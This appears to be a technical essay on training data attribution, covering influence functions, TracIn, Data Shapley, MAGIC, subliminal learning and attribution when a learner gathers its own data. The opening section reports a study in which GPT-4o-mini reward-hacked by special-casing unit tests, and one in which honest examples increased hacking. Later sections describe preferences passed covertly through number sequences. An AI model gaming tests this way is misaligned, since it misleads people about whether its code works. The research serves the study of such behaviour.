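The reverse of inoculation can make a model worse even when every answer it trains on is good. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them, and it did so in 28% of its replies. The researchers used an automated judge and their own inspection to keep only honest solutions, which left 146 examples. They then trained one copy of the model with the original system prompt and another without it.

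The copy that trained with the prompt hacked less on new problems of the same kind. The copy that trained without it hacked more than the original model, although it had never trained on a hack. The examples contained written reasoning as well as code. Half mentioned the tests, and 32% included an intention to pass them. Training on these examples without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests without being asked.

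A simple calculation shows how honest examples can do this. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 20% of its replies and hacks in 30% of those, so it hacks in 6% of all replies. If training makes it think about the tests in 50% of replies and hack in 20% of those, its overall hacking rate rises to 10%. If a model already thought about the tests in 90% of its replies and hacked in half of those, training it to the same figures would lower its hacking rate from 45% to 10%. In the experiment, the same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model tested, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

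Turner regards the result as support for the idea that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. The support is only indirect, because the experiment used fine-tuning on selected replies rather than reinforcement learning, and the suspicious reasoning was part of the text the model learned to reproduce. A commenter on the post pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning is different from strengthening the internal computation that produced it. Gradient updates make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, and that change could involve a different computation.

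Training on the code alone would show how much of the effect came from the written reasoning. Testing the claim about internal computations would also require keeping the prompt and the complete reply the same. One could start with two networks that give the same replies with the same probabilities but for different reasons, train both on identical replies and rewards, then test them in a situation where those reasons lead to different actions.

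## Tracing behaviour to examples in a fixed training set

Training on 146 honest solutions made GPT-4o-mini hack more often, but some of those solutions may have had no effect. The half that mentioned the tests seems most likely to have caused the increase. One could check by leaving out individual solutions, training again and measuring the hacking rate. Data attribution methods estimate the results of such experiments, usually without running them. In the simplest case, the training set is fixed, meaning that all the examples exist before training begins and nothing the learner does changes them.

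Two methods can give the same example very different scores, often because they have different attribution targets. An attribution target is the exact counterfactual quantity that a score stands for.

### What the scores stand for

Training on a fixed set of $N$ examples lowers their average loss, where the loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $z$. To trace a behaviour, we also need a number that measures it, such as the hacking rate or the model's loss on a test example.

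The most direct quantity to estimate is the leave-one-out effect, which is the measurement after training on the full set minus the measurement after training without example $z$. Calculating it for all $N$ examples takes $N$ extra training runs.

Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, avoid the retraining. If $\theta^*$ minimises the average loss, the parameters without $z$ are approximately

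$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

and the loss on a test example changes by about

$$\frac{1}{N} \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

At the minimum, the loss gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing $z$ leaves a small net gradient, and the parameters move until it returns to zero. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction, so its inverse converts the net gradient into the distance they move. If the loss curves 100 times less sharply along one parameter than along another, the same gradient moves that parameter 100 times as far.

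Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at a number, and its loss is half the squared error. With the examples 0, 0, 0 and 4, the best guess is 1 and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the last example is 1 − 4 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing that example would lower the guess by 0.75. Removing it would actually lower the guess by 1, to 0. With 100 examples, the predicted shift would be only 1% too small.

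TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run instead of starting from its result. A step of size $\alpha_t$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\alpha_t \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\alpha_t$ times the product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every step that used $z$ gives

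$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

This method needs no Hessian, and in practice it uses a few saved checkpoints instead of the full training run. Its derivation assumes that each step uses a single example and no momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

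TracIn also counts only the immediate effect of each step. Later steps can erase or amplify it. Unrolled differentiation keeps track of this with a quantity $r_t$, the sensitivity of the parameters at step $t$ to a reduction in the weight of $z$:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\alpha_t}{B} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch of $B$ examples, and the last term appears only when the batch contains $z$. If $\alpha_t H_t$ is 0.1 in some direction, each step removes a tenth of the remaining effect in that direction. After 50 steps only 0.5% of the original effect is left, but TracIn would still count it in full.

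*Data Shapley* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide the model's performance among the training examples. If $V(S)$ is the performance after training on the subset $S$, the value of example $z$ is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z} \frac{V(S \cup z) - V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

The paper proves that, up to a constant, no other formula meets its conditions for fair valuation. The formula averages over every order in which the examples could join the training set, so it includes what $z$ would add to very small sets, even though nobody would train the real model on those.

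A run-specific effect is the difference that removing $z$ would make to the model produced by one particular training run, with the starting parameters, the order of the other examples and all other random choices held fixed. This effect can depend on when $z$ appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions use only the final model, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data.

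| Target | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The example is missing | The other examples and the training method, but not necessarily the random seed |
| Influence function | The example's weight falls very slightly | The other examples; the parameters stay near the finished model's |
| TracIn | Nothing; it adds up changes in loss during training | The recorded run |
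| Data Shapley | The example joins training sets of every size | The training method |
| Run-specific effect | The example has no weight in one particular run | The starting parameters, the order of the data and all random choices |

### Two copies of the same example

Suppose a training set contains two identical examples. A model trained with at least one of them shows a certain behaviour (scored 1), and a model trained with neither does not (scored 0).

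| Method | Copy that training meets first | Copy that training meets second |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Change in behaviour at each step | 1 | 0 |
| Data Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a training set contains two copies of an example, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. As with two identical gradients under a length limit, removing one copy changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is 0, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. An influence function also gives each copy 0, because slightly reducing the weight of one makes no difference. TracIn, which follows the training run step by step, gives all the credit to whichever copy came first. Removing both copies removes the behaviour, but adding the leave-one-out scores does not predict this because both are 0.

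All of these numbers are correct. Someone who must delete one copy at its owner's request needs the leave-one-out effect, and someone reconstructing how this model learned the behaviour needs the order of events. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a payment, but it rewards copying. If one owner adds another duplicate, each of the three copies is worth a third, and that owner's share rises from a half to two thirds.

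Real training sets contain many near-duplicates. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces something resembling an artist's work. Whether the work caused the resemblance depends on what the model would have produced without any of that artist's work in its training set. If each picture makes the others redundant, scores for single pictures could all be close to zero.

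### What influence functions measure in deep networks

For simple models such as logistic regression, influence functions predict retraining well. In neural networks they often do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tried to find out why. They deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times for each network, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the results of several kinds of further training. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the correlations were:

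| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | Bae and colleagues' alternative target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, the individual figures in the first two columns mean little, though their contrast with the last column is clear. For example, a few extreme cases probably produced the small network's correlation of −0.55, since the rank correlation is 0.01.

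Some of the mismatch with retraining is approximation error, because the formula approximates a nonlinear response as linear and software can only estimate the inverse Hessian. These errors were small in most of the networks. Most of the mismatch arose because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining from scratch. It starts from the finished parameters, whereas retraining can end at a different minimum. Practitioners also add a constant to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, and this *damping* acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum. Most training stops earlier, so when training continues without the example, some of the change in the model comes from the extra training.

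The alternative target, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, builds these differences in. It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{N}\ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the finished parameters, $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's, and $\lambda$ is the damping. In words, it makes the finished model worse at $z$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

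Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the usual one, and show that these estimates still help to find mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same target for language models. However, this target is the effect of an edit to a finished model, so estimates that correlate highly with it do not establish what would have happened to GPT-4o's flattery if its training had been different.

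### One example against the noise between runs

Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because the same data can produce different models. Suppose that removing an example lowers the hacking rate by 0.1 percentage points on average, while the rate varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it would be needed for the difference to be twice its standard error, so a single retrained model gives almost no evidence about the example's effect. *f-INE* (2025) found that estimated scores from influence functions, TracIn and a newer method called TRAK were also inconsistent when the training data arrived in a different order.

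Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the model produced by a training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how that distribution would change without the example. On this view, the poor match between influence functions' predictions and single retrained models does not prove that influence functions are broken, because randomness in training would hide even a correct prediction.

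Removing an example can change the distribution of outcomes across training runs without changing the average. Suppose that with a certain example in the training set, half of all runs produce a model that always flatters and half produce one that never does. Without the example, every run produces a model that flatters half the time. The average is 50% in both cases, so a score based on averages is zero, even though the example makes the outcome of any one run unpredictable. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example whose removal moved the average most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most. On handwritten digits, they used their method to predict which examples could be removed to make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

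They also give influence functions a new justification. They prove that if training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The result holds even if the loss has several minima. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. Language models may stop far short of a minimum, though, and in the small transformer that Bae and colleagues tested, stopping early was the largest source of mismatch.

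### Differentiating through a whole run

Another way to deal with the noise is to fix the seed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example an adjustable weight, normally 1, and treats the final measurement as a function of all the weights. It calculates the exact gradient of this function by working backwards through the run from the finished model, reloading the parameters and the batch at each step and adding up each example's contribution to get its score. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it adds their scores.

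The standard test is to retrain the model many times with the same seed, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training data, and then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a Google language model that the researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

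The method needs a separate pass through the training run for each measurement, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training. It also works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the weights has a small and steady effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Researchers can often find a smooth variant, but this does not help someone who wants to explain a model already trained with a non-smooth procedure.

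In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed when there are many measurements. A single backward pass can handle a weighted combination of measurements, so their method, SPELL, chooses informative combinations and estimates the individual scores from them. They tested it on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, with 500 measurements to explain.

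| Method | Backward passes | Rank correlation, 1% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.45 |
| 100 of the 500 measurements, one at a time | 100 | 0.41 |

SPELL beats the other low-compute methods, but it is just over half as accurate as MAGIC when it uses a fifth of the passes. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they do not show that the method can trace a behaviour to pretraining data.

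The test rarely checks how a method handles redundant examples. If two copies of an example are enough to hide each other's effect, a random 1% of the data contains both only about once in 10,000 draws. A method can therefore score almost perfectly and still fail on duplicates. Gunn criticises random deletions more generally, because they may not represent the most important uses, such as removing many closely related examples.

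Gunn's own method goes beyond adding up scores. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be 1 if the corresponding copy is missing and 0 if it is present. The behaviour in the duplicate example is then

$$f(w_1, w_2) = 1 - w_1 w_2$$

Near $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, both slopes are zero, so any method that relies on slopes predicts that removing both copies has no effect. The product term predicts the effect correctly. Storing such a term for every pair or larger group of examples would be impossible for a large training set, so Gunn stores random summaries of the terms, and a modified training run can calculate these summaries directly. People do not need to specify in advance which behaviour they will ask about.

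Gunn proves a limit on the error by assuming stability, meaning that the terms for larger and larger groups shrink fast enough. The computation and storage needed grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so predictions ten times as accurate need about a hundred times as much of both. So far, the evidence that real training is stable comes from a minimal set of experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model.

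### A preference passed on through numbers

All of these methods score examples for a given learner. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows how much the score can depend on that learner. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design, in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trains only on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 family models and a Qwen model, but not between models with independently chosen starting parameters. This suggested that teacher and student had to share a starting point.

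A simplified version of their explanation shows why sharing one would help. Let $\Delta$ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference, and $g$ the gradient of one of the network's outputs on a number prompt. The change shifts that output by about $g \cdot \Delta$. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match the shifted output takes a step proportional to $(g \cdot \Delta)\, g$. Its movement in the direction of $\Delta$ is therefore proportional to

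$$(g \cdot \Delta)(g \cdot \Delta) = (g \cdot \Delta)^2$$

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher even though the prompt has nothing to do with cats. A student with different parameters has its own gradient $g'$ and its own direction $\Delta'$ towards liking cats, so its movement is proportional to $(g \cdot \Delta)(g' \cdot \Delta')$, which can have either sign. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that even with a shared start, an update on number prompts must also carry over to prompts about animals, through the parameters that both kinds of prompt use.

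Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small language models released in versions with different starting parameters and data orders. Some of the released models shared starting parameters when they should have differed, so the researchers trained replacements. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, filtered the teachers' number sequences and trained students on them. Control students trained on numbers from the original model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical size of the rise in those cases.

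| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, but the medians exclude failed runs, so the average effect between different models is smaller still. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary text. The original finding therefore still holds as a large difference in degree between same-model and different-model transfer. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when they trained all of the student's parameters, which counts against the claim that the effect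 is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

The data are a cause of the preference by the but-for test, because students trained on the original model's numbers did not acquire it. The student's parameters are also a cause, since numbers from a biased teacher usually have much less effect on a different model. Tang and colleagues separated the two by pairing teachers and students from different stages of Pythia's pretraining. Some versions were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one, and others were better at acquiring one. The product of one value for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close the two stages were, accounted for about 95–98% of the variation. As with the factors of a single update, there is no one right way to divide this product into shares, so the cause is the teacher and student together.

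Even for one pair, the preference may not trace back to particular sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in its 10,000 replies. In three Pythia models, this preserved 40–92% of the transfer. Much of the signal in those models therefore lay in how often each number appeared, which leaving out one sequence would hardly change. In OLMo models, only 5–36% of the transfer remained, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others.

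Some sequences can still affect the student more than others. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) used the current student to score how strongly each sequence favoured the preference. Choosing new training data by this score produced a stronger preference than choosing it at random in all six combinations of model and trait.

A shared starting point matters less when the teacher's signal is more explicit. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word, including animal names. The preference then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. When they used only the teacher's most likely words and removed animal names from the calculation, some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model, but almost none passed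 from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

In that experiment the student wrote the text it trained on, so an early update could change the later training data. Influence functions, TracIn and Data Shapley all assume that this does not happen, as Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*.

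## Tracing behaviour when the learner gathers its own data

When a learner gathers its own data, each training record can affect the result in two ways. The record changes the parameters, as it would in a fixed training set. The changed learner then acts differently, so it gathers different data. In the toy chat model, rewarding a warm reply makes warm openings slightly more common. The next batch therefore contains more warm replies, and rewarding those makes warm openings more common still.

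*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) described such a loop in the system that placed advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The system's click predictions helped determine which advertisements users saw. Those advertisements affected clicks, whether users came back, how much advertisers bid, and the data available to train the next click model. Rege works out what such a loop means for tracing behaviour to a single record.

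### Replay and re-collection

Replay means rerunning training with one record changed and all later data kept the same. Re-collection means changing the same record but letting the resulting learner gather its later data again. If the learner has no influence on its data, the two give the same result on average, so the distinction does not matter for methods designed for fixed training sets.

Rege alters a record by changing its weight in the update. At a weight of 1 the learner trains on the record as usual, and at a weight of 0 it learns nothing from it. The event still happens either way. If a robot knocks over a cup, the cup ends up on the floor whether or not the robot learns from it.

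The unit is an *occurrence*, one record as the learner met it at one moment of one run. Rege's main example shows why the moment matters. A learner repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine, and picks arm 1 with probability $p$. After a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \begin{cases} \eta R/p & \text{after arm 1} \\ -\eta R/(1-p) & \text{after arm 0} \end{cases}$$

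where $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing the reward by the probability of the chosen arm is called importance weighting. It compensates for how seldom the learner tries an unlikely arm, by making each try count for more. With a step size of 0.0079, a reward from arm 1 raises its probability from 0.1% to 73%, or from 50% to 50.4%. The content of the record is the same in both cases, so no single score for that content could describe its effect.

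Re-collection holds everything fixed up to and including the altered record. Holding the later data fixed as well would turn it into replay, while holding less fixed would average over different histories, so the result would no longer be about this particular occurrence.

### The two parts of the effect

Let $c$ stand for one possible sequence of later data. If the altered record has weight $w$, let $Q_w(c)$ be the probability that the learner gathers $c$, and $M_w(c)$ the final measurement after it has trained on $c$. The measurement could be the model's rate of flattery, for example. The full effect of a small change in weight follows from the product rule:

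$$\frac{d}{dw}\sum_c Q_w(c)\,M_w(c) = \sum_c Q_w(c)\,\frac{dM_w(c)}{dw} + \sum_c \frac{dQ_w(c)}{dw}\,M_w(c)$$

The first sum on the right is the expected replay effect. It keeps the probabilities of the future data unchanged and counts only how the changed learner responds to those data. The second sum is the effect of the shift in future data. It is zero if the record does not change the probabilities of the future data, or if all possible future data lead to the same measurement.

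The split is exact only for small changes in a record's weight. Removing a record adds a third term, because the learner gathers different data and also learns differently from them.

Research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the population they make predictions about, makes a similar distinction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates *learning*, or doing well on current data, from *steering*, or moving the data to where good predictions are easier. For example, an online shop can learn what its customers want or push them towards products that suit the shop.

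Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, derive the same two parts for PPO and call them the optimisation effect and the sampling effect. Their method extends unrolled differentiation. If $r_j$ is the small change in the parameters after update $j$ of a later round, then

$$r_j = (I - \eta H_j)\,r_{j-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell(x)\,\big(\nabla\log P(x)\cdot r_0\big)$$

where $H_j$ is the average Hessian for a batch of $b$ records, $P(x)$ is the probability of gathering record $x$, and $r_0$ is the change in the parameters when the round began. The first term is the same as for a fixed training set. In the second, $\nabla\log P(x)\cdot r_0$ measures how much more likely the changed learner is to gather $x$, and the loss gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ gives what $x$ teaches it.

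In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $P(x)$ with the policy's probability of the recorded action in the recorded state. Their second term therefore accounts for changes in what the learner does in each state, but not for changes in which states it reaches. Including the term made almost no difference on two simulated robots but improved the estimates on FrozenLake, a small grid game.

### When replay gives the wrong sign

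The two parts can point in opposite directions. Suppose arm 1 almost always gives a reward of 1 and arm 0 almost never does, but the learner has not discovered this. Before round 2, it picks arm 1 with probability 0.001, and its step size is 0.0079. The table shows what happens if the probability of picking arm 1 rises by 1%, treating the arms' reward probabilities as exactly 1 and 0.

| Round 2 | Chance, from 0.00100 | Final probability of arm 1 | Chance, from 0.00101 | Final probability of arm 1 |
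|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays 1 | 0.00100 | 0.7297 | 0.00101 | 0.7161 |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 0.99900 | 0.00100 | 0.99899 | 0.00101 |

Let $f(p)$ be the final probability after arm 1 pays. Its slope at 0.001 is about −1,361. After arm 0 pays nothing, the final probability is still $p$, so the slope is 1. Replay keeps the original chances of the two outcomes and averages the slopes:

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p) = 0.001 \times (-1361) + 0.999 \approx -0.36$$

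Re-collection also takes into account that a higher $p$ makes the learner more likely to try arm 1 and end at 0.730 instead of 0.001:

$$f(p) - p = 0.730 - 0.001 \approx +0.73$$

The full effect is the sum, about +0.37, so a small rise in the probability of arm 1 before round 2 raises that arm's average final probability, even though the replay term is negative.

The negative term comes from importance weighting. When arm 1 gives a reward, its log-odds rise by $0.0079/p$, which is 7.90 if $p$ is 0.00100 but only 7.82 if $p$ is 0.00101. With the higher $p$, the learner starts 0.01 higher in log-odds but gains 0.08 less, so it ends lower. If the increase were the same for every $p$, starting higher would always mean ending higher, and the replay term would be positive. The ordinary policy-gradient update would not produce this reversal, because the increase it gives hardly depends on $p$ when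 $p$ is small.

A record from round 1 could have put the learner in this position. Suppose the probability of arm 1, the better arm, was 0.001008 until a rare payout from arm 0 lowered it to 0.001. This payout raised the final probability of arm 1 according to replay, but lowered it according to re-collection. Both effects are only about three in a million because the payout barely changed the learner's behaviour.

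The replay term is also an average over possible second rounds. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the learner picks arm 0 and gets nothing. Replaying such a run gives a slope of +1, which has the right sign but is nearly three times too large. The average is negative only because the rare remaining runs have a slope of −1,361.

Rege's own proof uses a case where the reversal occurs in nearly every run. A payout from arm 1 has just raised the probability of choosing that arm from 25% to 50%. Arm 1 always pays, arm 0 nearly always does, and the step size in round 2 is greater than 1. If that step size is 1.5 and arm 0 pays 99% of the time, the slope of the final probability with respect to the first record's weight is −0.02 under replay and +0.22 under re-collection. This reversal is much larger, but it requires a learner that makes very large updates: a single payout from arm 1 in round 2 raises the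 probability of choosing it from 50% to 95%.

The explanation in the main text of Rege's paper contradicts the paper's update rule. It describes a learner that picks the worse arm, gets no reward, and therefore shifts to the better arm. But the rule multiplies each update by the reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. The proof in the appendix avoids this mistake because it starts from a case where the learner gets a reward.

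### What a log can reveal

Even unlimited replays do not, in general, reveal the full effect. Rege proves this with a set of two-round environments. In round 1 the learner meets a record that leaves its internal state at 0, or at −1 if the record has no weight. In round 2 the environment flips a coin that lands heads with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma \times \text{state}}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a property of the environment, and the final measurement is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In normal training the state is 0, so the coin is fair whatever the value of $\gamma$. Replay keeps the result of the flip, so every replay gives an effect of zero. Yet if the learner had not learned from the first record, the chance of heads would have been 2% with $\gamma = 4$ and 98% with $\gamma = -4$. These two environments produce identical logs and identical replays. The replays lack any information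 about how the environment would respond to a different learner.

In many cases, that response is partly known. Rege proves that logged data are enough if the learner affects the future only through its actions and the log covers every future that the changed learner could produce. New situations and rewards may depend on what has already happened, but not directly on the learner's parameters. The researcher must also know the update rule and the probability of each action, and be able to calculate the final measurement for a changed learner.

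Under these conditions, one can replay each logged future with the altered record and weight the result by

$$\prod_{s>t} \frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{recorded}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where $t$ is the round of the altered record, and $a_s$ and $x_s$ are the action and the situation in round $s$. Everything that the environment contributes is the same for both learners, so it cancels. In the slot-machine example, raising $p$ from 0.00100 to 0.00101 gives logged rounds with arm 1 a weight of 1.01 and leaves the weight of the others almost unchanged. The weighted average is then exactly the re-collection result.

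Reinforcement learning on a language model can meet these conditions if the prompts and the grader stay fixed, because the model's words are its actions and their probabilities are known. It would not meet them if developers tested the model between rounds and chose new prompts based on results missing from the log. The changed model might have performed differently on those tests, and we could not tell from the log which prompts it would then have received.

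The answer is in the data but is not easy to extract, because the theorem assumes that the researcher knows the probability of every possible future after the altered record, and a single run supplies only one future. Even many runs can miss a rare action. If 100 runs share the same first round and each then picks arm 1 with probability 0.001, there is a 90% chance that none of them picks it, in which case the weighted estimate would be about +1 instead of +0.37. The weights also multiply over time. If the changed learner were 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, that future would get a weight of about 21,000, and a few such futures would dominate the average.

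The alternative is to gather new data. For performative prediction, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the indirect effect by shifting each parameter slightly up and down in turn and collecting data under each resulting model. This would be impossible for a network with billions of parameters. Tracing a behaviour to particular records requires only one change, training again without them. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, reports a check of this kind on a behaviour planted in a language model.

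### How far small steps help

Rege also proves that the gap between the full effect and the expected replay effect shrinks with the square of the step size. The step size is squared because it affects both how far the altered record moves the learner and how much difference the later data can make. The next table repeats the slot-machine calculation with other starting points and step sizes. It covers only the second of these effects, because it starts from a given change in $p$.

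| Probability of arm 1 before round 2 | Step size | Replay term | Future-data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0079 | −0.36 | +0.73 | +0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | +1.00 | +0.0006 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.95 | +0.05 | +1.00 |

A step size of 0.0079 is small for an arm with a probability of 0.5 but very large for one with a probability of 0.001. The theorem therefore requires the probability of each arm to stay above some minimum $m$, and the step size to be no more than $m/(1-m)$. For a minimum of 0.001, the limit is about 0.001, so the step size in the reversal above was about eight times too large.

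The guarantee is much weaker for long runs. If the step size is constant and $n$ rounds remain, the gap in the final probability of arm 1 is at most

$$\frac{n^2\eta^2}{16\,m^3}$$

With a minimum probability of 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, the replay effect is at most 0.0025. With one round left, the gap is at most 0.00006, so replay is a good approximation unless its own effect is just as small. With 100 rounds left, the limit on the gap is 0.625, or 250 times the largest possible replay effect. Halving the step size does not help if the learner then needs twice as many rounds, because $n\eta$ stays the same. The true gap may be far below the limit, but the theorem does not establish that replay is accurate over a long run.

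Liu and colleagues' result for PPO has a similar weakness. They prove that the sampling effect can stay small relative to the optimisation effect over many rounds if the step size falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record. With a constant step size, their argument would allow the gap to grow exponentially. They do not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

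### Letting the data respond for a few rounds

Rege defines a compromise between replay and re-collection, in which later data respond to the altered record for a limited number of rounds. Two copies of the learner train on the same stream of data, but one gives the altered record its new weight and the other gives it the usual weight. The altered copy chooses the actions for the first $L$ rounds after the record, and the unaltered copy chooses them from then on. The altered copy continues to learn from the results after the switch, and the final measurement is taken on that copy.

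This gives the expected replay effect when $L = 0$ and the full effect when $L$ covers all remaining rounds. Each round that $L$ covers adds its own contribution, so the error is exactly the sum of the contributions from the rounds left out. A round contributes a lot only if the altered record still affects the learner, that difference in the learner changes the data, and the change in the data affects the final measurement.

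The number of rounds needed depends mainly on how fast the record's effect fades. If the effect shrinks by 10% per round, the other two factors stay constant, and training continues for a long time, the upper bound on the error falls to 1% of its starting value after 44 rounds of re-collection. If the effect does not fade and 100 rounds remain, reaching 1% takes 99 rounds. Adding a round can also make the estimate worse, because contributions can have opposite signs. A researcher who stops after a few rounds therefore needs some evidence that the remaining contributions are small.

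Tracking how the data respond to a change in the learner for only a limited time leaves out later changes in the data. Measuring the learner earlier leaves out later learning as well. Some methods for PPO measure early, scoring a record by its effect on the policy shortly afterwards. Liu and colleagues give examples from LunarLander, a simulated landing task, of records that look harmful at first but prove beneficial over several rounds.

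### Three choices behind every attribution claim

Much of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods arises because they measure different things. Rege classifies them by which unit they use, how they treat later data, and what quantity they explain. The table follows that classification and adds the method of Liu and colleagues. A replay buffer stores past experience that a learner trains on more than once.

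| Method | Unit | Later data | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution within one run on fixed data | One occurrence | Do not depend on the learner | The finished model |
| Influence of experience in a replay buffer | One stored experience | The buffer stays fixed | The final agent's performance |
| Local attribution for PPO | One record or episode in a recent batch | Respond for a short window at most | The policy soon afterwards |
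| Off-policy evaluation | One step in an archive | The archive stays fixed | An estimate of how good a policy is |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in an update | Respond, to a first approximation | The final policy's estimated return |
| Rege | One occurrence | Respond fully | The finished learner |

The choice of unit can make a record look unimportant. Liu and colleagues' unit is a single use of a record, and in their setup for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO makes 20 passes over each batch. If one use is left out, the learner still uses the record in the other 19 passes. As with duplicated training examples, each use could have a small effect even if the record as a whole had a large one.

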